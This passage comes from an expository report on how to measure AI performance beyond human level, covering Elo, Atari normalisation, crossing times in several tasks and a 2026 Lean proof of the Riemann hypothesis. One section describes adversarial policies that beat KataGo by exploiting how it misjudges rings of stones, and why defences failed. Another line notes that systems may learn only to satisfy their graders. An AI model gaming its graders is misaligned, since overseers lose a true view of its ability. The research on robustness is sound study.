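$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2882 - 3558)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1.69}} \approx 0.98$$

Carlsen at his peak could therefore expect about 2 points from 100 games, which might mean 4 draws and 96 losses. The formula has no maximum rating. If a new engine outscores the old one by 10 to 1, its rating will be 400 points higher, even if no human could tell the two apart.

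This calculation has a weakness, because the two ratings come from different pools. Carlsen earned his against other people, while the engine's rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 100 points to everyone on one list would not affect predictions within that list but would change comparisons with the other. If the engine list were 100 points too high relative to the human one, the engine's real lead would be 576 points and its expected score 96.5%. If it were 100 points too low, the expected score would be 98.9%. Only games between the two pools can determine the offset, and these become less informative as the gap widens, because the human nearly always loses.

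Long chains of comparisons also assume that score ratios multiply. If A outscores B by 10 to 1 and B outscores C by 10 to 1, the formula predicts that A will outscore C by 100 to 1. A might do worse than that if C's style suits A badly.

Human performance also changes. AI Impacts suggests that the human record in chess is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. The gap between people and machines can therefore understate how much the machines have improved.

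Elo ratings also need a way to decide who won. In chess, the rules determine the winner. If two systems write essays, a judge has to choose the better one, and the ratings stop separating the systems once the judge can't tell which essay is better.

Beating the opponent isn't always the right goal, though. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) discusses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. The total payout grows each turn, but whoever stops gets the larger share. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn and expects an equally logical opponent will conclude that they should stop immediately. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly let it continue at first and earn more as a result. A program that always stopped at its first chance would get more than its opponent in each game but less than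 people typically earn. Ismail therefore requires a superhuman system to beat people in at least one game, never do worse than its human opponent, and never play in a way that experts would judge below average.

### Human-normalised scores

Many tasks produce a score without an opponent, so researchers can compare a machine's score with that of a person chosen as the reference. The best-known example uses video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console.

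In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 of these games from the screen and the score alone. Points mean very different things in different games, so Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, gave the results on a common scale, with random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

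DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's level in over half of the games. Later programs scored far above 100%, which the formula allows. These higher scores are much harder to interpret, as these four games illustrate. The last column puts the best score on the tester's scale.

| Game | Random play | Tester | Best score | Best score, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | -20.7 | 14.6 | 21 (the maximum) | 118% |
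| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 (human record) | about 830% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 (human record) | about 3,000% |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 999,999 (human record) | about 15,200% |

Each percentage compares a program's improvement over random play with one human tester's improvement over random play. The tester's improvement covers a different fraction of the available range in every game, so the percentages can't show in which game a program has greater depth. A program that plays Pong perfectly gets only 118%, while one that gets 1,000% at Chopper Command is still far behind the best human.

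The tester was also a weak reference. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the human baseline represents someone with two hours of play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records for 58 games on the tester's scale and got a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%, so it appeared well above human level. When Toromanoff and colleagues set each game's world record to 100% instead, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

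A single result can look very different on the two scales. MuZero's score of 799 at Breakout, reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is about 28 times the tester's level but only 92% of the record holder's. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, later reported a program with a mean score of 10,078% on the tester's scale, or about a hundred times human level, but it beat the human record in only 24 of 57 games.

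Switching to world records doesn't solve the problem of averaging. In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) gives the program Agent57 a mean of 126% on the record scale, but also reports that the leading programs hadn't broken at least 35 of the 57 records, so a few very high scores must have pulled the mean up. Toromanoff and colleagues had limited this effect by capping each game's score at 200% of the record. On this kind of capped scale, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* gives the 2023 program an average of 77% and concludes that no program has reached 80%. Some researchers cap the tester's scale at 100%, which is reasonable for checking breadth but removes all information about performance above the tester's level. Agent57 led on that capped measure, even though MuZero had a higher uncapped mean and median.

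The time limit matters too. Humans set many of the records over several hours, while researchers often stop a program after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Extending the limit from 5 minutes to 30 would multiply its score by about six, even if it played no better.

Despite these problems, researchers still use the 2015 tester's scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) takes its human scores for 26 games from the original DQN results. A fixed reference helps compare programs over time, but beating it isn't enough to call a program superhuman, since that requires beating every individual.

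### Speed and cost ratios

A speed ratio is the time a person needs for a task divided by the time a machine needs to do it to the same standard. A cost ratio compares the price of the same work when done by a person and by a machine. These ratios are easier to interpret than game scores because ten times faster means the same thing for translation as for chess. They also have no obvious maximum at the human level.

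It is difficult to hold the standard of work constant when comparing speed. A fast translation with more mistakes isn't the same task done faster. Good human timings can also be hard to find. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI converted Bun, a software project with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Calculating a speed ratio would require knowing how long a competent human team would have taken to produce an equally good version.

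A system can also be fast at doing a task but slow at learning it. Fan calculates that the 100 billion video frames used to train Agent57 amount to 52.7 years of continuous play, about 230,000 times the two hours given to the human baseline. Fan argues that a superhuman program should beat people on learning efficiency as well as final score. This seems too strict a definition, since a finished program can be useful however long it took to train. But learning speed matters a lot for tasks where practice is expensive or rare.

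An AI system's cost advantage over human labour can grow without any gain in ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Over those ten years, the cost advantage would grow about a millionfold. That could transform the economy, because people could afford to do much more, but the system would be no better at the work.

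### Human-team equivalents

Another approach is to ask how many people it would take to match a system. Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for superintelligence at tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, a group they compare in size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

Nobody could realistically run this comparison. Ten thousand experts at $100,000 a year each would cost $10 billion over the decade, for a result on only one problem. Anyone applying the threshold has to estimate human performance from history. One possible guide is what a research field achieved between 2010 and 2020, though this would probably overstate what the group could do, since real researchers acquired better tools during that time.

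A group's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to beat. Ten thousand people can check ten thousand documents at once, but chess players can't combine their strength so easily. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by taking the best result the group could achieve, whether from an optimally sized team or one outstanding member. Under the 2010 rule, chess experts could use an engine, and by then the best engines already had higher ratings than any human. A new system would therefore have to beat the engines of 2010 as well as the people.

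A more practical version is to test whether a system could replace a particular team. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it if a leading AI company could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A company could in principle run this test, but few would want to remove their coders to do so.

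The AI Futures Project's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", shows how team equivalents can mix Bostrom's three forms. It required the productivity of a company in which every coder was as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. A few very fast copies or many slower ones could both reach that level, but they would be good at different projects. In the newer model, making the workforce a hundred times larger helps roughly as much as making each coder ten times faster. That ratio is an assumption about coding and would be different for work that is easy to divide, such as checking documents.

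### Problems that no human had solved

Solving an open problem that many capable people have tried and failed to solve is strong evidence of a machine's depth. Among recent AI results, Genewein and colleagues list a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups. When a computer can check each step of a proof, the evaluation also doesn't rely on an answer key that may be faulty.

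However, an open problem gives only a pass or a fail, so a system that barely solves it gets the same result as one that could solve a far harder problem. How much human effort has gone into a problem is also uncertain. Thousands of people have worked on some famous problems, while some obscure ones have been open for fifty years mainly because hardly anyone cared about them.

The number of problems a system solves is not a very good measure of its performance. A system that attempts 10,000 problems and solves 20 gets the same count as one that attempts 20 and solves them all. Running more copies of a system would raise the count even if no single copy became more capable. A minor puzzle also counts as much as a central conjecture, and each problem can count only once.

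Humans may have failed to solve a problem for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Ismail notes that researchers proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The proof relied on a computation too large for anyone to do by hand, so the program was far beyond human reach on that question but useless for almost any other.

### A definition based on the size of the gap

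Outperforming the best human by a tiny margin is enough to make a system superhuman, but superintelligence is supposed to be far better. The AI Futures Project gives this a size. Its definition requires the AI's lead over the best humans to be "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional, and this must hold for nearly every kind of cognitive task. The phrase "2x greater" could mean three times as large, but the project's notes make clear that it means twice. If $s$ is ability on some scale,

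$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

Chess provides a rough illustration. AI Impacts quotes 2200 as professional level, which puts the best human, Carlsen, at 2882, 682 points above the professional. The definition requires an engine to lead Carlsen by twice that margin, or 1,364 points, which means a rating of 4246. The 2020 engine, at 3558, fell 688 points short because its lead over Carlsen was almost exactly as large as his lead over the professional. At a rating of 4246, an engine would concede about one draw to Carlsen in every 1,300 games.

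The answer depends heavily on who counts as the median professional:

| Rating of the median professional | Bar for the definition | Result for the 2020 engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 5646 | Misses by 2,088 |
| 2200 | 4246 | Misses by 688 |
| 2500 | 3646 | Misses by 88 |
| 2600 | 3446 | Passes by 112 |

The AI Futures Project uses the median performance that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, would reach if given professional training. Using this group instead of the people who actually do a job keeps the standard from depending on how selective a profession is. In chess, this median would probably be below 2200, because people who become professionals tend to be unusually talented. A lower median would raise the bar further. Uncertainty about the engine's position relative to the human rating list also matters, but an error of 100 points wouldn't change the result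 at 2200.

The project measures the gap in standard deviations as well as Elo points. It finds the percentile an AI would occupy in an imaginary, unlimited population of comparable people, then uses a normal curve to convert that percentile into standard deviations above the median. If abilities in the population follow a normal curve when measured in Elo points, this gives the same bar as the Elo calculation. Otherwise the two bars can differ.

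The standard-deviation version avoids the limit on percentiles by extending far beyond any real population. If the best human is one in a million, they are about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. Superintelligence would then begin at 14.3 standard deviations, a level that about one person in $5 \times 10^{45}$ would reach if ability followed a normal curve. Nobody can check whether it does that far out, so the definition is more a choice of mathematical scale than a comparison with possible people.

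### Why a claim about growth needs a unit

A monotone rescaling, such as taking logarithms or squaring positive numbers, changes the numbers on a scale but keeps their order. If system A is better than system B before the rescaling, it is still better afterward, but the gap between them can become much larger or smaller.

Suppose an engine starts level with the best human and gains 200 Elo points every two years, while the human does not improve or decline. Its progress over time follows a different curve in each of three units.

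| Year | Elo lead | Expected score against the human | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 3 |
| 4 | 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 6 | 600 | 97% | 32 |
| 8 | 800 | 99% | 100 |

The engine's lead grows steadily in Elo points, almost stops growing in expected score, and grows exponentially in points won for each point lost. All three columns contain the same information, so someone could correctly describe the engine as making steady progress, reaching a plateau or pulling away faster and faster, depending on the unit.

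Changing the scale can also reverse the result under the AI Futures definition. If the 2200-rated professional is set to 1 and every other player is scored by how many points they would win for each point the professional wins, Carlsen scores about 51 and the 2020 engine about 2,480. The engine's lead over Carlsen is then about 49 times his lead over the professional, so it easily meets the definition. It did not meet the definition in Elo points, where the two leads were about equal. The definition therefore needs to specify a scale as well as a ratio, and the AI Futures Project does so by using standard deviations.

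In its notes, the AI Futures Project describes a similar disagreement about how to measure progress in AI research. Davidson and Houlden's model converts improvements into the equivalent number of parallel workers, while the project considers the quality of research judgement a more natural unit. Both choices are defensible, but "twice as good" means something different in each.

Some units of measurement can make progress look explosive. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project expects that an AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. It argues that the time horizon would then be infinite, so the graph would have to shoot upwards at some point even if the underlying improvement were unremarkable.

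The choice of unit also affects claims about what more computing power will achieve. Genewein and colleagues expect rapid growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They conclude that AI capabilities might grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. Part of this uncertainty exists because nobody knows which problems will turn out to be hard. Another part will remain until someone chooses a unit, because a capability that grows linearly in Elo points grows exponentially in the ratio of points won to points lost.

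A claim that the gap is growing quickly is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, as in "the engine's lead grew by 100 Elo points a year" or "the cost of the same work fell by three quarters". Another option is to record the dates on which machines passed human milestones, such as the level of a beginner, a professional and the best player alive. Rescaling can change how far apart the milestones seem to be, but it can't change those dates.

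## Chess, Go and image recognition before and after human level

The longest records of machine performance before and after human level come from programs built for a single task. AI Impacts, a research group, compiled much of this record in a series of short studies. For each task, it chose a low human milestone (usually a beginner) and a high one (the best human, or the nearest substitute), then looked for when programs reached each. If champions are only slightly better than beginners on the scale of possible performance, machines should get from one milestone to the other quickly.

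### Chess from 1957 to 2020

AI Impacts set the beginner level in chess at 800 Elo and dated the first program at that level to 1957, but the evidence for that date is weak. It comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source. A 2002 magazine chart, also unsourced, shows a machine above 1000 Elo as early as about 1950. AI Impacts used Moravec's figure because he seemed more reliable.

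The later data are much better, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association played thousands of games between programs and published ratings. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the association's list, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating up to then. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one short match doesn't establish a higher rating.

The 2006 date is approximate. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list but puts the crossing in 2005, when the leading program, Shredder 9, was rated 2808. The association last calibrated its ratings against human players in 2000, and they may have drifted since. If they were 100 points too low by the time of the crossing, programs passed Kasparov's record in 2002, or in 2008 if they were 100 points too high.

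With AI Impacts' dates, the pace inside the human range was

$$\frac{2902 - 800}{2006 - 1957} = \frac{2102}{49} \approx 43 \text{ points a year}$$

and the pace above it, up to the rating of 3558 in July 2020, was

$$\frac{3558 - 2902}{2020 - 2006} = \frac{656}{14} \approx 47 \text{ points a year}$$

AI Impacts gives the length of the second stretch as 11 years in its summary and 14 in its main text. The dates support 14. The 11 may come from counting only to 2017, the year of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The difference matters because 656 points in 11 years would be 60 a year, which would look like a speed-up after machines passed the best human.

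The human record rose by only 31 points between 1999 and 2014, so the engines' lead grew almost as fast as their ratings. On these averages, the lead grew at a steady rate, but the underlying figures vary a lot.

| Period | Best program, start to end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 |
| 1984 to 2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| 2006 to July 2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |
| End of 2020 to end of 2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 |

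Progress within the third period was uneven too. The top rating rose by 303 points in 2008, when the association moved to a much faster computer and a new version of Rybka appeared, then barely changed for five years. The comparison also depends on the 1957 rating. If the true figure was 1200, the average pace within the human range would fall from 43 to 35. But engines neither stalled nor sped up sharply when they reached the level of the best human in any version of these numbers.

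### Whether the pace held to 2026

Ratings on the Swedish list nearly stopped rising after 2020, and the association discontinued it at the end of 2023. Part of the slowdown occurred because the list failed to measure some of the improvement. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), the top three programs are within one point of each other, and each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 42 points. Two of those programs, Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 15, have identical ratings. But on the Computer Chess Index (2026), version 15 leads version 13 by 59 to 98 points, depending on how much computing time the programs get.

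The index runs every version of Stockfish on the same computer, so its ratings show what better software achieves without better hardware.

| Thinking time per player, plus a little per move | Version 8 (November 2016) | Version 12 (September 2020) | Version 18 (January 2026) | Points a year, 2016 to 2020 | Points a year, 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 3032 | 3326 | 3553 | 77 | 42 |
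| 1 minute | 3279 | 3488 | 3627 | 54 | 26 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 3309 | 3530 | 3665 | 58 | 25 |

The rate of progress roughly halved after 2020 at every time limit. Stefan Pohl, who tests Stockfish with 30 minutes per player, rates version 16 (June 2023) at 3811 and version 19 (September 2026) at 3905, a gain of about 30 points a year. He rates a development build from November 2026 at 3920.

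Pohl's method probably makes the gains look larger. He starts games from openings chosen to reduce draws, and these strongly favour White, which won 36.5% of 39,000 games while Black won 0.1%. He finds a gain of 64 points between versions 16 and 18, while the index shows 20 to 44. The Stockfish team's own announcements give the most favourable figures, such as a gain of "up to 46" points from version 17 to version 18, where the index shows 10 to 31.

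The old pace of 47 points a year included hardware improvements, so it isn't directly comparable with these software gains. But better hardware probably adds little now. The Swedish list of December 2022 rates three programs on both a 2007 processor and a 2017 one, and the newer processor raised their ratings by 19, 37 and 77 points, or about 2 to 8 points a year. Even including hardware, engines given more than a few seconds have probably been improving by around 30 points a year since 2020. The lead over humans is still growing, but more slowly than before.

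Nobody can say with much confidence how large that lead is. Stockfish 18 is rated 3665 at the index's longest time limit and 3875 on Pohl's list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists it at 3829 for one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 4093 for another. These lists use different opponents, openings and time limits, and each has its own zero point. Pohl labels his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human-scale ratings exist for engines this strong. Subtracting Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 from these ratings gives differences of about 800 to 1,200 points, and there is no good reason to prefer any one of them.

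### Crossing times in other tasks

Go programs took more than 30 years to advance from beginner to superhuman level, although the starting date is mostly a guess. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that programs were better than beginners by 1987. Grace bases this on informed estimates from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote an early Go program. Fotland warned that the early data are poor because programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings.

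The range ends in 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. In October, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that AlphaGo Zero would win most games against Ke Jie if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against him. Grace's estimate is based on the Elo assumption that winning odds multiply along a chain of opponents.

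Go programs passed the best humans much faster than chess programs had. In a 2017 paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated four versions of AlphaGo on one scale. The version that beat the European champion in October 2015 had 3,144 points, and AlphaGo Zero had 5,185 two years later. That is about 1,000 points a year, more than 20 times the long-run pace in chess. Ratings based on games between closely related programs can exaggerate differences, but probably not by a factor of 20. The steady growth in chess after programs reached human level is therefore not a general law.

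For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and warns that the accounts there conflict. It puts beginner level at about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television. Part of the evidence is a report that IBM's share price rose after a demonstration to shareholders. It puts the high milestone at 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title without ever winning a match against him. The study counts 13 further years of progress, up to the 2007 proof that perfect play leads to a draw.

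StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, is the least certain case. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates beginner-level AI to the game's release in 1998, based on conversations with people who write programs for it. The high milestone is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against MaNa, a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's professional circuit. They played StarCraft II, the sequel to the 1998 game, so the two milestones belong to different games.

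Korzekwa labels this final level superhuman in his table but claims only a "broadly high professional level" in his text. The text is right, since Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players in 2019, so as many as 135 people may have played at its level or above. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than a person can, and Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. A program that wins through speed and accuracy is better at the game as a whole, but its strategy may be no better than a good player's.

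Machines crossed the human range faster in image recognition than in chess or Go. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and in the standard test the participant names five possible categories for each picture and succeeds if one is correct. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people, all AI Impacts researchers or their friends. They had no time limit, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The high milestone was the 5.1% error rate of an annotator who had practised on several hundred pictures and was tested on a sample of 1,500. The neural network AlexNet passed the beginners' median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a Microsoft network passed the annotator in 2015 with 4.5%.

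Both milestones are approximate. The weakest of the five beginners had a 26% error rate, about the same as the winner of the 2011 ImageNet contest. For the higher milestone, the difference between 5.1% and 4.5% is only about one standard error, given the number of pictures the annotator labelled. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and requires half that error rate for superhuman performance, which moves the date to 2017. It also reports that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. In a breakdown of a leading 2016 program's errors, only 43% were actual mistakes by the program. Later gains on this test are therefore a poor measure of how far machines have surpassed people.

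For limit hold 'em, a form of poker, the same project's estimate is 18 years, from Loki, a better-than-average program in 1997, to Cepheus, which was essentially unbeatable in 2015. An earlier program had already beaten a team of six professionals, so a looser standard for the end point would shorten that period by several years.

AI progressed more slowly on medical images than on photographs. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from pictures of the back of the eye. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems started just below the level of individual experts but took around ten years to reach it.

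| Task | Low milestone | High milestone | Years between | Main weakness in the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the human record, 2006 | 49 | No source for the 1957 rating |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 | Conflicting accounts; six draws |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 | Early strength is a guess |
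| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 | Two different games; not superhuman |
| Limit hold 'em | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 | Starts above beginner level |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 | Covers only the top of the range |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 | Five beginners and one expert |

The human range wasn't small in most of these tasks. Board-game programs took decades to cross it, even though researchers were working on them for most of that time. In the table, tasks that started later took less time, but this may reflect how the tasks were selected. Most of these studies date from 2020 and cover tasks that machines had already mastered or nearly mastered, so a task with a starting date of 1998 could enter the table only if its crossing took about 22 years or less. Slower tasks,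 such as handling objects as skilfully as a person, are missing because machines haven't yet crossed the human range in them.

### What drove the gains past human level

A chess or Go program has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and the evaluation estimates who is winning in the positions the search reaches.

Faster hardware, which lets an engine search further, used to matter more than it does now. The Swedish list rates the Mephisto London, a 1990s chess computer, at 2089 on a 12 MHz processor and 2195 on a newer 33 MHz one, a gain of 106 points from roughly tripling the clock speed. Modern engines gained less than that from a decade of hardware progress, although these ratings are too uncertain to say exactly how much less.

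Better software has had the same effect as a faster computer. According to the Stockfish team, version 17 (2024) analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 (2021) at about the same quality. The team had earlier estimated that Stockfish 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, though nobody has played this match. If the champion took three minutes over a move, the engine would have 0.18 seconds.

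For decades programmers wrote chess evaluations by hand, with rules such as a bonus for a well-placed knight. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network that had learned to evaluate positions. It scored 168 points higher than version 11 at the shortest time limit on the Computer Chess Index and 90 points higher at the longest, less than eight months after version 11's release. Version 11 had gained 29 and 47 points over its predecessor. All the versions ran on the same computer, so hardware can't explain the jump, though version 12 also included other improvements.

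AlphaZero is an even clearer case of evaluation making up for search. In 2017 it played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero had learned chess entirely through self-play:

1. The program plays against itself, using search to find better moves than its neural network would pick at first glance.
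2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and who won.
3. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the process repeats.

This loop doesn't depend on human games, so it need not stop at human level. Silver and colleagues tested this in Go by training one network on expert human moves and another of the same design through self-play. The network trained on human moves was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

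AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played without looking ahead, compared with 5,185 for the full program. Search therefore added about 2,100 points, slightly more than the entire gain since the 2015 version of AlphaGo. Extra hardware during play can't account for the gain since 2015. The AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used 48 of Google's specialised chips, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0 with four. The contributions of search and the network can't be neatly separated, though, because the network learned from moves that the search found.

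Chess engines also improved without self-play. Stockfish 11 still had a hand-written evaluation, but its developers rated it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero just over two years before. Stockfish, now the strongest conventional engine, has since combined the two approaches. Its developers trained version 18 on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. For version 19, they used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions.

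### How people beat superhuman Go programs

In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which is one of the strongest Go programs and also learned through self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacking program didn't play Go well by ordinary standards, and human amateurs could beat an early version of it. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced the vulnerability but didn't eliminate it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacking program had never trained against.

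People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

Elo ratings can't represent these results, because they give each player a single number and here each of three players tends to beat the next in a circle. A 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the attacker should have been far stronger than KataGo, which was itself far stronger than any human. Yet amateurs could beat an early attacker.

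It helps to separate average strength from worst-case strength. Let $w(o)$ be a program's chance of beating opponent $o$, and let $p(o)$ be how often it meets that opponent. Then

$$\text{average strength} = \sum_o p(o)\,w(o), \qquad \text{worst-case strength} = \min_o w(o)$$

Ratings measure something close to average performance. KataGo's average win rate against human players was nearly 1 as long as they all played normally, but its worst-case win rate was below 0.03. Once people learned the strategy that beat it, the average could fall too, because opponents no longer all played normally. Training through self-play does little to prevent this, since a program's copies share its weaknesses and rarely exploit them.

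Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, published in 2024. The first came from KataGo's own developers, who had already trained the program on hand-made positions containing the trick. For the other two, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a series of new attackers, and trained a Go program with a different type of network. Some defences stopped the attacks already known, which made the weakness harder to find but did not fix its cause. When the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers again won most of their games, usually with variations on the same ring.

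This is a bad sign for patching, because Go should be an easy place to do it. The rules are fixed, the attack is well understood, and a computer can generate any number of practice positions. Go programs still beat everyone who plays normally, so it's fair to call them superhuman, but that claim needs a condition when opponents can study the system and look for its mistakes.

Nobody has published a trick like this that lets amateurs beat the best chess engines. But chess engines have been poor at evaluating some positions, such as fortresses, in which the side with fewer pieces can hold out indefinitely. Stockfish's developers say version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, which were already far above human level.

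### From games to general work

Games suit machines unusually well. The rules determine the possible moves and the winner, so a program can simulate games and practise without a person checking its work. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. A program learning to run a company or treat patients has no comparable simulator, and it may have to wait years to find out whether a real decision was good.

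ImageNet is closer to ordinary work than chess or Go because people supplied the answers. Machines quickly surpassed the trained annotator, but errors in the labels soon made further progress hard to measure. Experts disagree more about much professional work than about the contents of a photograph. A system could get better at such work without anyone being able to show it, or it could learn only to satisfy its graders.

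The records in this section also come from programs built for one task each. AlphaGo gained about 1,000 points a year in Go without getting better at anything else. These records are better evidence about the parts of general work that resemble games, such as finding a proof that a computer can check or making a program run faster. There is good reason to expect machines to keep improving at such work after they pass the best human. The speed is much harder to predict, because programs were gaining about 50 points a year in chess and about 1,000 in Go when they passed the best human.

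## Where general-purpose systems now exceed the best humans

General-purpose models have also produced better results than the best humans in a few fields. Judging each result requires knowing which humans the system was compared with, how far ahead it was, and how much people helped. Mathematics has the most striking results. It also has the best evidence, because computers can check proofs.

### What the Riemann hypothesis is

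Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A theorem from the 1890s gives the average rate at which they thin out. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's summary, the Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the primes deviate from that average.

Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$. A standard estimate of it is

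$$\mathrm{Li}(x) = \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

For a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 129. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant $C$, the error never exceeds

$$C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which for complex numbers $s$ with real part above 1 is

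$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

Mathematicians extend this function to every other complex number except 1. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. A zero with a larger real part $\beta$ would cause errors in the prime count that grow roughly like $x^\beta$. When $x$ is a trillion, $x^{0.9}$ is about 63 billion, while $x^{0.5}$ is a million.

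*The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions an online database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all with real part 1/2. But there are infinitely many nontrivial zeros, so checking them one at a time could never prove the hypothesis.

### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and 14 compressed files on his website. The files contained his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in Lean. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), he worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November.

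The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, in which functions over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. In outline, the method has three steps:

1. To limit the number $N$ of points that satisfy some equation, construct a function that is zero at all of them.
2. Make it zero to a high order $m$ at each point, so that its first $m-1$ derivatives are zero there too.
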